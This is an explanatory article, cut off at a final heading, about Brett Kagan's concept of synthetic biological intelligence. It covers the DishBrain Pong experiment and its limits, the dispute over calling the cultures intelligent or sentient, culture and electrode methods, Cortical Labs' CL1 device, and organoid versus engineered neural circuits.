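# Brett Kagan's concept of synthetic biological intelligence and his plan for developing it

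## What Kagan means by synthetic biological intelligence

Synthetic biological intelligence (SBI) is a name for systems in which living brain cells, grown in a dish and connected to a computer, behave in a way that serves a goal. Neuroscientists have kept neurons alive on electrodes for decades, but the name is newer. It became widely known in October 2022 through an experiment in which cultures of mouse and human neurons moved the paddle in a simplified Pong, an arcade game in which the player slides a paddle to hit a ball.

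Brett Kagan, the neuroscientist who led that experiment, is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that builds such systems. He owns shares in the company and has an interest in related patents, as he declares in the paper on the experiment, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* by Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022).

A neuron signals by firing, which sends a brief electrical spike along its fibres to other cells. Neurons taken from an animal keep firing in a warm dish of nutrients, where they grow new fibres and form a network about one cell deep. Laboratories can also make human neurons from adult donors' skin or blood cells, without taking brain tissue. They reprogram the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which multiply and can become many other cell types, and then induce the iPSCs to become neurons.

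The floor of the dish is a multielectrode array (MEA), whose tiny electrodes detect the firing of nearby cells and can deliver small pulses that make cells fire. SBI depends on using both functions in a closed loop. Software reads the firing, uses it to change something in a real or simulated world, and sends back stimulation that depends on the change.

### The Pong experiment

Kagan's team called their system DishBrain. Each array held cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, with either about 800,000 taken from mouse embryos or roughly a million grown from human iPSCs. The team fixed the layout of the array in advance. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area signalled the ball's position to the cells. Activity in some "motor" regions moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

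In the position signal, the choice of electrode gave the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate gave its distance. The rate rose from 4 pulses a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it was at the paddle's wall. An early pilot had used only the choice of electrode, and rallies grew longer as the team added information.

One pass round the loop begins when the ball leaves the far wall on a course that will take it below the paddle. The software pulses the electrode that stands for that position, and neurons near it fire and excite others across the dish. Every 10 milliseconds the software counts the spikes in the motor regions. If the "down" regions are busier, the paddle moves down. This changes the ball's position relative to the paddle, so the software sends the next pulses to a different electrode, and sends them faster as the ball approaches.

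If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second, identically every time, and the rally continues. If it misses, random electrodes deliver pulses at twice the voltage at random times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball sets off again in a random direction. The software rescales the motor regions' activity because chance differences in growth often make one region more active than another. It contains no trainable decoder, so any learning has to happen in the cells.

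Nothing here rewards the cells in the ordinary sense. The feedback comes from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. It holds that any self-organising system that stays distinct from its surroundings acts so as to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. If p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to a sensory input o, then the "surprise" of that input is −log p(o), and the free energy F is never smaller than the surprise:

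F ≥ −log p(o)

Lowering F therefore lowers the upper bound on surprise. A system can do this by revising its model to predict the input better, or by acting to make the input more predictable. A model can learn little from random pulses, so if the theory is right, a culture should drift towards whatever activity prevents them, which in this game means hitting the ball.

The main experiment compared the average number of hits per rally in the first 5 minutes of 20-minute sessions with the average in the remaining 15. It had three controls: arrays holding only nutrient medium, neurons that moved the paddle but received no signal about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise drove the paddle.

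| Group | Sessions | Independent samples | First 5 minutes | Last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Medium only, no cells | 80 | 6 arrays | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Neurons without ball signal | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Simulated paddle, random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the two groups of neurons that received the game signals improved significantly. In the last 15 minutes, the human cultures beat the cell-free arrays by 0.83 standard deviations (Hedges' g, a standard measure of effect size), and the mouse cultures beat them by 0.55. Against the noise-driven simulation, the gaps were 1.68 and 1.30. Paddle movement alone does not explain the cultures' advantage, since the simulated paddle moved the most without any benefit to performance.

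The cultures played poorly in absolute terms. The best scored 1.13 hits per rally, compared with 0.87 for a dish with no cells, and human cultures still missed the opening ball in 48% of rallies. Part of the human cultures' steep improvement was recovery from a bad start, since they did significantly worse than dishes with no cells in the first five minutes. Kagan's team suggest that the cells were at first controlling the paddle badly, or perhaps exploring.

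A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual full feedback, with random pulses after a miss and a predictable burst after a hit. Others received silence instead of both signals, though the ball still restarted in a random direction. A third group received no feedback, so the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued. In the last 15 minutes, rallies under full feedback were 43% longer than the same cultures' resting baseline, compared with 21% with silence and 8% with no feedback. Only full feedback produced a significant rise in rally length within the session.

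The paper's supplementary tables include results from arrays without neurons, which can be compared with these percentages. Arrays with medium alone came out 14% above their baseline, and arrays with electrically inactive kidney cells came out 19% above. The 21% gain under silence is therefore hard to distinguish from what the apparatus produces without neurons, while the 43% gain is well above it.

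The claim that feedback matters seems well supported, but why it works is less clear. The team estimated surprise from the entropy, or disorder, of the cells' firing. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and jumped after random pulses, as the theory predicts. It jumped even higher after silence, though the cells learned less from silence than from random pulses. The random pulses were also stronger than the ordinary ones, and the silent condition removed the signals for both hits and misses, so the comparison cannot isolate unpredictability as the cause. Kagan and colleagues call the entropy results supportive but "not conclusive", and mention a more conventional explanation, in which regular pulses stabilise the connections that were active at a hit and random ones disrupt those that led to a miss.

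The study's design had other weaknesses. The team did not randomise the experiments or blind the people running them, although they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis. The main statistical test appears to treat each session as a separate observation, but the 239 sessions in which neurons played came from only 20 cultures, so the results probably look firmer than they are. The learning also did not reliably last. Cultures seemed to start afresh in each session, which the team attributes to using cortical cells, a type not specialised for long-term memory.

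### The definition, clause by clause

The 2022 paper used "synthetic biological intelligence" (SBI) for the way the cultures organised their activity towards a goal in response to sparse information about the consequences. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) defined SBI more fully in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, as the result of "intentionally synthesizing a combination of biological and silicon substrates *in ..." for the purpose of goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behaviour.

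Intentional synthesis rules out anything that grew or evolved without a designer, such as an animal's brain. People must synthesise the combination of cells and hardware, but the cells themselves can be natural. DishBrain, for example, counted as SBI with neurons dissected from mouse embryos as well as with human neurons.

The clause on substrates requires both living matter and silicon. A chip that imitates neurons does not qualify, and neither does a brain organoid (a three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue grown from stem cells) with no electronics attached. Neurons are the usual biological ingredient, but the wording would allow other cells.

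SBI differs from brain-computer interfaces because its biological tissue is "in vitro", meaning outside any living organism. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is also goal-directed and joins neurons to silicon in a closed loop, but those neurons are part of a person. Kagan and colleagues reserve the term SBI for systems that use selected biological material as one component of a larger machine. The distinction depends on where the tissue is, and the computation could be much the same in both cases.

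The last clause is the most important and the least precise. Read literally, it makes SBI depend on what the builders intend, so a culture built to play Pong would count even if it never improved, while an identical culture built to test a drug's toxicity would not. Elsewhere the same review uses the term for intelligence actually displayed through goal-directed behaviour, which is the 2022 usage. SBI can therefore mean either a type of device or an ability that has been demonstrated, and readers have to check which meaning a given claim uses.

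The goal raises a separate difficulty, because hitting the ball was the experimenters' goal and the culture received only different patterns of stimulation. The 2022 paper itself describes the behaviour as "externally defined" goal-directed behaviour. The review gives no test for what counts as "otherwise intelligent". It puts "intelligence" in quotation marks and notes that people understand the word in different ways, with different implications for how to describe these systems.

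The review also relies on the word "embodied", which it uses more narrowly than readers might expect. In a footnote to their manuscript, Kagan and colleagues explain that an embodied system is separate from an external environment and can act on it and be acted on by it through a closed loop. They add that the word implies no inherent capacity. A culture connected to Pong is embodied in this sense, even though it has nothing like a body.

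The review also names three technological preconditions:

- stem-cell and synthetic-biology methods that can supply neurons in quantity and variety
- hardware and software that can record from the cells, let their activity act on an environment, and return the result, ideally in real time
- theories of how neural systems compute, which suggest how to draw useful behaviour out of them

On this account, SBI requires theory as well as cells and machinery. In the Pong experiment, whether the same neurons on the same array improved depended on the feedback, which the researchers chose on the basis of a theory. SBI can in turn help test theories of intelligence, which are very hard to test inside a living brain. The review therefore predicts that theory and SBI will develop together, with each experiment refining the ideas behind the next.

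### The dispute over "intelligence" and "sentience"

The title of the 2022 paper stated that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", and "sentience" became the most controversial word. In March 2023 *Neuron* published a letter of protest, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023). It has thirty authors, most of them neuroscientists, at institutions in North America and Europe. They describe a widespread negative reaction among scientists and call it legitimate. They dispute the 2022 paper's central claim, that a single layer of cortical neurons can organise itself "to display intelligent and sentient behavior".

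Kagan's team replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). The reply addresses complaints that the paper oversold its results and courted media attention, that its use of the terms was "unsupported", that its introduction left out earlier work, and that misunderstandings of this kind could feed ethical debates.

On the main criticism, the team replies that they meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. Writers on the free energy principle give everyday words technical meanings. "Surprise" is a measure of improbability, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentience" is responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, as defined in the paper's introduction. The team adds that scholars had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their usage.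 They concede that citations were missing, which they attribute to lack of space, and agree that the field needs shared terms.

The defence works better for the body of the paper than for its title. The introduction explains what "sentience" means in the paper, but people who see only the title miss that explanation, and most people take the word to involve feeling something. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids the word because some writers use it for consciousness in general, others for experiences that feel good or bad, and others, citing Kagan, for mere responsiveness. If "sentience" means only responsiveness, the title is defensible, but the word adds little to "learn", which is already in the title.

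Whether "intelligence" is the right word is harder to judge. The cultures changed their activity in a way that improved their score, and did so only when their actions had consequences. Whether that counts as intelligence depends on how strictly one defines the term, and citing 71 definitions does not help much, because almost any adaptive system will satisfy one of them. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022) when the paper appeared, Tara Spires-Jones thought the work "super cool" and unsurprising, and described what the dishes did as simple circuit responses. Kagan was more guarded in Science in Public's press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, than in the paper's title, and spoke of "something that resembles intelligence".

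The critics have a fair case that the team oversold its work. According to the reply, the team promised no cures and carefully briefed experienced science reporters. But the same press release had a subheading to the effect that living neurons reveal more about the brain than AI ever will, and the paper's introduction suggested that a general form of SBI might arrive before artificial general intelligence. Neither claim follows from a gain of about a quarter of a hit per rally.

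Kagan next tried to settle the vocabulary by agreement. In *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) invited researchers from any relevant field to help define a list of contested terms. They proposed that authors state whether they are using a word empirically, for something measurable, or in a "nominally qualitative" way, for something subjective. "Learning" would normally be empirical, because changes in behaviour reveal it, and "phenomenal consciousness" would be nominally qualitative, because no robust measure of it exists.

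The procedure is a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Large language models would survey existing usage to provide a starting point, and a weighted majority vote would decide any term on which the experts still disagreed. The 2024 paper lists the terms and describes the method, but leaves the definitions to be settled through this process.

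The plan's authors argue that earlier guidelines lacked authority because selected experts wrote them, yet volunteers for this one register on the website of Cortical Labs, which has a commercial interest in what people call its products. None of the thirty critics is among the call's seventeen authors. Definitions from this process would carry more weight if some of those critics took part.

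## The cells, hardware and software that the system needs

An SBI system consists of wetware (the living cells), hardware that keeps the cells alive and exchanges signals with them, and software that controls this exchange. Researchers have worked on each of these for decades, mostly separately. In the review *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) suggest that the difficulty of combining them may explain why so few studies have shown cultured neurons processing information in a meaningful way. Ten of the review's eleven authors work for Cortical Labs, which sells a machine that combines all three.

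### Growing the neurons

Early experiments relied on neurons from rodent embryos, and DishBrain still used them alongside human cells. Kagan's main objection to rodent neurons is that the supply cannot grow fast enough. In the 2023 review, Kagan and colleagues say it grows linearly at best, because making more cultures means killing more animals. iPSCs from a single human donor can supply a very large number of cultures.

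Animal tissue also gives researchers little control. They can choose a broad region, such as the cortex or the hippocampus, but they can hardly change the proportions of the cell types in it, and other laboratories struggle to reproduce the resulting cultures. Animal neurons differ from human ones, which matters when modelling human disease.

Lifespan is a weaker argument for using iPSCs. According to the 2025 review, cultures of animal neurons usually last for weeks, and for months at best. But Cortical Labs says the human cultures in its own device last up to six months, so switching to iPSCs may not have made the cells last much longer.

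The 2023 review's claim that iPSCs remove all the concerns about animal tissue is too strong. *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (Tanveer, Patel and colleagues, 2024), a guide that Kagan co-wrote, warns that cell lines can accumulate mutations as they divide and need strict quality control. The method of turning iPSCs into neurons also affects how the whole culture behaves, according to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

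One method, stepwise differentiation, imitates the development of the embryo. Researchers first block certain signalling pathways, which turns the iPSCs into neural stem cells. These form rosettes, a flat counterpart of the tube from which the embryo's nervous system develops. Researchers then use growth factors to multiply the stem cells, and other chemicals to steer them towards becoming particular kinds of neuron. These chemicals imitate the signals found at different positions in the embryo, and both the dose and the timing matter.

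Growing the neurons takes months. In the cultures that Tanveer and colleagues photographed, rosettes had formed by day 14, neurons typical of the cortex's deep layers had appeared by day 55, and the cells carried markers of maturity by day 90. The process produces a mixture of neurons and glia, the nervous system's supporting cells, so researchers who want only one type have to sort the cells by their surface proteins.

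The faster method forces the cells to express a gene that normally helps set a neuron's identity. The best-known examples are NGN2 and ASCL1, whose proteins switch other genes on or off. Researchers can deliver such a gene with a virus or as RNA, or build it into the cell line so that a drug activates it. The cells then often skip the stem-cell stage. Combined with other genes or chemicals, NGN2 can produce several types of neuron, including excitatory and motor neurons, and ASCL1 can help produce inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others.

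Forced expression produces reproducible and nearly pure cultures, but Kagan and colleagues doubt that a single cell type can reproduce activity that depends on several types interacting. They describe a Pong experiment in which untreated NGN2 cultures showed hyperactivity resembling epileptic seizures and did not improve at the game. In the review, they do not attribute these results to the purity of the cultures, though one would expect such problems in a network with too little inhibition.

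They propose looking for a "minimal viable brain", the smallest set of neural cell types that supports a given information-processing ability. They expect to find several, because different functions probably need different cells, and they want researchers to benchmark each one. A search might begin with excitatory neurons alone, test them on a task, and then add inhibitory neurons and glia until the ability appears. Forced expression would be useful because it produces each cell type separately.

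This is still a research goal, and the review gives no recipe for any function. A list of cell types may not be enough, since the cells' arrangement could matter as much as their type. The review recommends comparing unpatterned layers, modular layers and organoids.

### Keeping the cells alive

In most laboratories, neurons live in an incubator that controls temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. Researchers feed them by moving the dish to a sterile cabinet, removing old medium with a pipette and adding fresh medium. This works for short experiments, but between feeds waste builds up and evaporation concentrates the medium, and each feed can let microbes in.

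Tanveer and colleagues photographed a culture that had been prepared carelessly and without antimicrobial agents. Microbes were not visible on the first day, but by day 6 they were competing with the neurons, and by day 14 they had almost entirely taken over. Cortical neurons taken from animals take 14 to 28 days to produce complex electrical signals, so contamination can ruin a culture before it is ready to use.

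Kagan and colleagues want to automate the cells' feeding with a perfusion circuit, which moves culture medium slowly and continuously past them. In the simplest design, fresh medium passes over the cells once and drains into a separate container. A recirculating design reuses the medium for a limited number of cycles before replacing it, and a more elaborate version adds filters to remove waste. The circuit also has to supply oxygen, either directly or through a gas-permeable membrane, and keep acidity and salt concentration stable. Sensors should track acidity, oxygen and the products of the cells' metabolism in real time.

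According to the review, no known commercial system combined all these features for long-term neural culture at the time. The review cites two custom systems as evidence that the approach is feasible. One perfused brain tissue while imaging it and recording from it, and the other sustained a whole kidney for up to seven days. Sustaining a kidney for that long is only distantly relevant to keeping neurons alive for months.

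Perfusion alone cannot feed thick tissue, because without blood vessels, nutrients diffuse only about 300 micrometres in from the surface. Tanveer and colleagues therefore advise keeping an organoid's radius below that distance so that the cells at its core do not die.

### Reading and stimulating the cells

Electrode arrays that record well often stimulate less well, and vice versa. Dense arrays use CMOS, the technology behind ordinary computer chips, to put amplifying circuits beneath thousands of tiny electrodes. Passive arrays have a few dozen larger electrodes, connected by metal tracks to circuits elsewhere. The 2025 review and the laboratory guide compare them as follows.

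| | Dense CMOS array | Sparse passive array |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Several electrodes per cell; can follow a spike along a fibre | General activity of the cells near each electrode |
| Data load | Very hard to process at full detail in real time | Manageable in real time |
| Stimulation | Usually fewer electrodes available | Usually all electrodes available |
| Electrode damage | Higher risk, because small electrodes concentrate the current | Lower risk, with finer control of charge |
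| Microscopy | Opaque chip | Usually transparent glass |
| Custom designs | Difficult to make | Easier to make |

Electrode damage matters more in SBI than in ordinary recording because a closed loop keeps sending pulses. If a pulse leaves charge behind, it can drive chemical reactions at the metal surface and permanently damage the electrode. Engineers therefore use pulses with two opposite phases whose charges cancel. Charge is current multiplied by duration, so −2 microamperes for 200 microseconds delivers −0.4 nanocoulombs, and +2 microamperes for the next 200 microseconds delivers +0.4 nanocoulombs.

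Kagan and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the research question. DishBrain used a dense CMOS array, while Cortical Labs' later device has only 64 electrodes. For training a culture, fast processing and well-controlled stimulation may matter more than detailed data on each cell.

Researchers can also use light to record from neurons and control them. Dyes or engineered proteins can make neurons glow when they fire, and light-sensitive proteins can make them fire on command or keep them quiet. These methods have limits that have kept them from replacing electrodes. According to the review, neurons in a dish can fire 200 to 300 times a second, but current genetically encoded voltage indicators resolve only up to about 100 spikes a second. Hybrid indicators, which combine a protein with a dye, can resolve more than 400, but they fade and the light can harm the cells. The review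 also reports that optical methods cannot record from and stimulate the same area at once.

Organoids are difficult to record from because both kinds of array are flat. The electrodes touch only the cells on the organoid's underside, and most of its neurons are too far above them to detect. Researchers are trying electrodes that penetrate the tissue, arrays that roll up around it, and flexible shells and meshes. Until one of these works well, the computer can't exchange signals with most of an organoid's extra neurons.

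### Open and closed loops

The software can treat a culture as a fixed component or try to train it. Reservoir computing takes the first approach. A researcher sends signals into the culture, whose tangled connections turn them into complex patterns of firing, and a simple model outside the dish learns to interpret the patterns. If x₁ to xₙ are the spike counts at n electrodes, a linear model computes a score

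ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

To distinguish two inputs, the researcher presents each many times and adjusts the model's weights w and constant b until its score separates them. The learning happens in the model, and the neurons get no feedback on whether its answer was right. The analysis can be done later, so delays hardly matter, and laboratories have used the method for classification with both monolayers and organoids. But accurate classification shows only that the culture responds differently to different inputs.

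Closed-loop training, as in the Pong experiment, aims to change the neurons themselves. Such a system may also contain a trained decoder, as long as the neurons still receive feedback. Kagan and colleagues argue that a culture can learn a task only this way, because any learner needs information about the outcome of its actions. Stimulation without feedback may still alter the connections between neurons, but there is no reason to expect those changes to be useful.

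In a closed loop, both latency (the delay between the neurons' activity and the system's response) and jitter (the variation in that delay) matter. Connections between neurons strengthen or weaken depending on millisecond differences in when the neurons spike, so late feedback may act on activity that had nothing to do with the outcome. Irregular feedback adds noise that researchers could mistake for a change in the cells.

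Systems controlled entirely by languages such as Python take more than 60 milliseconds to respond, according to Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) in *CL API*. A neuron firing 200 times a second would fire another 12 times before the system responded. Programmable chips called field-programmable gate arrays can respond in under a millisecond, but few biologists know how to program them, and changes take a long time. Hogan's team, who all work for Cortical Labs and include Kagan, combine the two approaches. Users write in Python, and a programmable chip handles the timing.

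### The CL1

Since 2025, Cortical Labs has sold the CL1, which combines neurons, electrodes, life support and a computer in a single unit. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used one through the company's cloud service. Their paper, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, reports that it holds about 800,000 human neurons made from iPSCs. The survey that several of them published in April gives eight million, probably by mistake, since Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* also reports 800,000.

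The array has 64 electrodes, of which 59 or 60 are usable, depending on the source. There are roughly 13,000 neurons for each usable electrode, so a program deals with groups of cells and cannot directly access most individual neurons.

Design + Industry's *Cortical Labs* describes a life-support module that continuously exchanges fluid, regulates temperature and filters waste, much like the recirculating design in the 2025 review. The six-month lifespan is the manufacturer's upper limit. Schottlender and colleagues say in their survey that cultures across the field currently last a couple of months.

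A CL1 costs $35,000 to buy or $300 a week to use remotely, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reports that the Swiss company FinalSpark rents access to organoids, each connected to eight electrodes, for $1,000 a month. CL1s fit into standard server racks, and a rack can produce up to 6 terabytes of data a day, according to a conference abstract by Kagan, Hogan and colleagues (2026). In October 2026 Cortical Labs linked 15 CL1s in a system called HIVE, which Thompson (2026) describes in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*.

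Users control the device through the CL API, a Python library. At its fastest, the loop runs 25,000 times a second, once for every reading the electrodes take. The system detects any spikes and passes them to the user's program, which has about 33 microseconds to choose a response. If the chosen electrode is idle, the pulse begins 80 to 120 microseconds after the program requests it. In a log printed by Hogan and colleagues, a program answers each spike with a pulse on the same electrode four or five readings later, which is 160 to 200 microseconds. DishBrain's latency was about 5 milliseconds, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*.

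The API also stops a program with an error if it takes too long, unless the user has allowed for the delay, so timing errors cannot build up unnoticed. A planned set of pulses enters the queue as a whole or not at all, and pulses on several electrodes can start together. Every spike and pulse has a timestamp. People without a device can run the same code on a simulator, although it may accept a set of pulses that the real hardware would reject.

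Hogan and colleagues care more about repeatability than about exact values. In their example, it hardly matters whether a pulse is 1.1 or 1.2 microamperes, as long as it is the same in every trial. They explicitly do not guarantee that the neurons will respond the same way each time. They show that the machine's timing is reliable, but they do not test whether cultures learn better with a faster loop. DishBrain's cultures improved with a slower one.

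### Getting information into the cells

Precise pulses are of little use if the neurons respond to different messages in much the same way. In July 2026 Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues used a single CL1 culture to compare several ways of encoding information. The task was to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. They shrank each image to four by four pixels and assigned one electrode to each pixel.

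The brightness of each pixel then controlled the timing of the pulses at its electrode. In rate coding, it set how often pulses arrived. In burst coding, it set the gaps between pulses within a short burst. In time-to-first-spike coding, brighter pixels produced earlier pulses, and in phase coding, brightness shifted the pulses relative to a repeating cycle.

In each experiment, the team first trained a decoder to recognise the culture's responses, without giving the culture feedback. They then kept the decoder unchanged and turned the feedback on. The culture received pulses at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second after a correct answer, and at 5 hertz for four seconds after a wrong one. A session covered 1,000 images and took about three hours. The table gives the best session for each combination of encoding and decoder, on a task where guessing would score about 50%.

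| Encoding | What the decoder used | Sessions | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Time of first spike | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Rate | Spike counts over time | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Rate | Time of first spike | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Phase | Spike counts over time | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Time to first spike | Time of first spike | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

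Burst coding looks much better, but the comparison is uneven. The best of 55 sessions will usually beat the best of two or three, even if the methods are equally good, and the team had far more chances to tune the burst settings. The team presents the results as evidence about one culture only.

The choice of electrodes also made a large difference. The 95.6% came from a set of four sessions in which the team sent the image through moderately active electrodes and used four strongly active ones for each kind of feedback. With 16 electrodes for each kind of feedback, the best burst session reached 87.6%, or 83.3% when some of the electrodes had drifted. Even 83.3% is well above the closed-loop results for the other codes, so burst coding probably has a real advantage in this culture.

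It is less clear that the neurons learned anything. The decoder could already tell the digits apart 91.9% of the time before any feedback, and the gain in the best session was under four percentage points. In every other row of the table, accuracy fell once feedback began. The study has no comparison with random feedback, which would show whether the small gain depended on the feedback being tied to correct answers.

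With four digits instead of two, accuracy was 50.6%, about twice what guessing would achieve. Schottlender and colleagues suggest that the culture may not be able to represent more classes under this scheme. In later experiments, the culture's activity also became concentrated in one small part of the array, and accuracy fell even after the team had optimised the choice of electrodes.

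## Organoids, engineered circuits and moral status

The CL1 culture that sorted handwritten digits was a flat layer of cells with little of the structure of a real cortex. If that limits what such cultures can do, tissue that more closely resembles a brain may do better, but it may also deserve more protection. Kagan has backed two ways of building better tissue, and he has argued that ethicists are wrong about where moral status begins.

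### The case for organoids

Organoid intelligence (OI) is a research programme that aims to compute with brain organoids. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues set out the plan in *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023). Most of them work at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, but Kagan is a co-author. He also co-wrote the Baltimore Declaration, a statement of the field's vision that came out of a workshop in February 2022. The OI paper treats his Pong experiment as a proof of concept, and describes the experiment's flat cultures as a poor copy of the brain's complexity.

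The researchers expect organoids to do better, partly because their cells are packed about as densely as those in a brain. In the organoids grown at Johns Hopkins, about 40% of the nerve fibres have a sheath of myelin, which speeds up signals, compared with about 50% in the human brain. Organoids in other laboratories have developed cortical layers and produced waves of activity comparable to those recorded from premature babies. The researchers also want to add more glia, which prune the connections between neurons during learning, and to find growing conditions in which neurons express "immediate early genes", which are active in cells that are forming a memory.

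All this makes organoids' ability more plausible but does not measure it. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown how myelin affects an organoid's performance, and that organoids lack the regional organisation and complex circuits that higher brain functions need. Their estimate that one organoid could theoretically store 800 megabytes appears to come from dividing a brain's supposed capacity of 2,500 terabytes by three million, the ratio of a brain's size to an organoid's. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had used organoids as learning systems, and the closest precedent they could cite was DishBrain.

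Some organoids have fewer cells than flat cultures. Those from Johns Hopkins are less than half a millimetre across and hold fewer than 100,000 cells, about a tenth as many as a human DishBrain culture. The team aims to grow organoids with 10 million cells.

Much of the plan concerns the interface, since flat arrays touch only an organoid's underside. The team's main solution is a soft shell that folds itself around the organoid, with electrodes on its inner surface, like the cap doctors use to record brain waves from the scalp. The paper's sample recording comes from three channels, so the team is still some way from the very high resolution it promises. The team also considers inserting Neuropixels, needle-like silicon probes that neuroscientists use in mice and rats. They calculate that a four-pronged probe in an organoid one millimetre wide would displace about 1.5% of the tissue and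 come within range of about 14% of the cells. Fine channels would deliver nutrients and also chemicals such as dopamine or serotonin, which researchers could use alongside electricity to send signals.

The test of learning is deliberately modest. An organoid has learned if it produces a particular response to a particular pattern of stimulation more often than before, and retains that response. Researchers would present electrical and chemical patterns, record the responses, give feedback based on them, and repeat the cycle. They would then check whether the connections between cells had changed. They could run the same test on a flat culture and compare the results directly.

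The neuroscientist Tony Zador told Zimmer (2025) of the *New York Times* that computing with organoids is "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for specific biological tasks and brains are not "arbitrarily flexible". He was predicting that organoids will not match silicon AI, which would be much harder than learning a simple response. His objection also applies to flat cultures and engineered circuits. Whether three-dimensional cultures work better than flat ones remains an open question. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, a 2025 review, attributes memory, reservoir computing and decision-making to both.

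### Engineering the circuit instead

In *Two Roads Diverged*, a paper in the August 2025 issue of *Cell Biomaterials*, Kagan compared OI with an alternative he called bioengineered intelligence (BI). BI means computing with neural circuits whose structure people have engineered. An organoid organises itself, so its makers can influence the result only indirectly, whereas the builder of an engineered circuit tries to decide which cells it contains and which groups of them connect.

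Several laboratories already build such circuits for other purposes. In his doctoral thesis at Lund University, Hörberg describes laying perforated microchannels over an electrode array to guide growing nerve fibres. The resulting networks were active in clusters, and they changed when he and his colleagues stimulated them with patterns that imitated sensory signals. A team at King's College London grows neurons in moulds that it later removes. The cells form a single stable circuit only when their number and the timing are right, according to the college's *Bioengineered neuronal circuit board mimics conditions of the human brain*. Otherwise they gather into separate clusters that do not connect reliably.

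This lets a builder test causes. Suppose a circuit of two connected groups of neurons learns a task. The builder can make another circuit from the same cells, without the connection between the groups, and see whether it can still learn the task. Removing one connection from an organoid without changing anything else is much harder.

Kagan's interest in this kind of control predates the BI label. In 2023 he described his company's work as "a mechanical and engineering approach to intelligence", according to Refractor's *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*. In the same article, he notes that the worm *C. elegans* has about 302 highly specialised neurons and wonders whether 30 would be enough if each had its own place in the circuit. If so, the next question would be whether many copies of that small circuit would make a more capable network. He says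 nobody knows the answer.

An engineered neural circuit lacks any feature its builder does not know to include. *Advances in construction and modeling of functional neural circuits in vitro*, a 2022 review, points out that self-organising tissue could in theory mimic the brain precisely, because its cells carry the programme for growing the whole organ. Kagan makes a similar point about cell types. Growing neurons by imitating embryonic development produces many subtypes that his team cannot fully identify. He says this variety has turned out to be useful, but he would still prefer to control it.

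This trade-off is a good reason to pursue both approaches in parallel, as Kagan proposes. If an organoid can do something that no engineered circuit can, it has a feature that engineers have missed. If a simple circuit matches the organoid, much of the organoid's complexity is unnecessary for that task. Researchers would learn more from either result than from work on one kind of tissue alone. Kagan also has a commercial interest in the engineering approach, since flat cultures like his company's are easier to pattern than a ball of tissue.

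The two approaches can also be combined. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes how researchers joined organoids with bundles of nerve fibres and then used light to refine their activity. The researchers designed the connections between organoids but let the tissue within each one organise itself.

### How the three labels relate

Kagan's papers consistently use OI for work with organoids and do not limit SBI to flat cultures. The 2023 review uses SBI as an umbrella term, and in a guide co-written with Kagan, Tanveer and colleagues call OI "a subset of SBI". *Two Roads Diverged* is compatible with this if OI and BI are both branches of SBI.

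However, OI and BI do not include everything that counts as SBI. DishBrain was the original example of SBI, but its neurons formed an unpatterned layer, which is neither an organoid nor, on a strict reading, a circuit with an engineered structure. The organoids joined by nerve fibres could arguably count as both OI and BI. OI also covers some work outside SBI, because its programme includes studying how disease affects organoids, and such experiments need not aim at intelligent behaviour.

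Other writers use "SBI" and "OI" differently. The OI paper, which Kagan co-wrote, applies "SBI" to his work with flat cultures and presents OI as the next step. The report on the 2022 workshop, *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, describes modelling cognition "as synthetic biological intelligence" and proposes OI as the name of the new field. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a 2026 review, treats SBI and OI as two names for one approach that uses flat or three-dimensional cultures. A claim about "OI" may therefore concern organoids alone or any neurons on electrodes. The difference matters in ethics because much of the debate there has been about organoids in particular.

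### Where moral concern should begin

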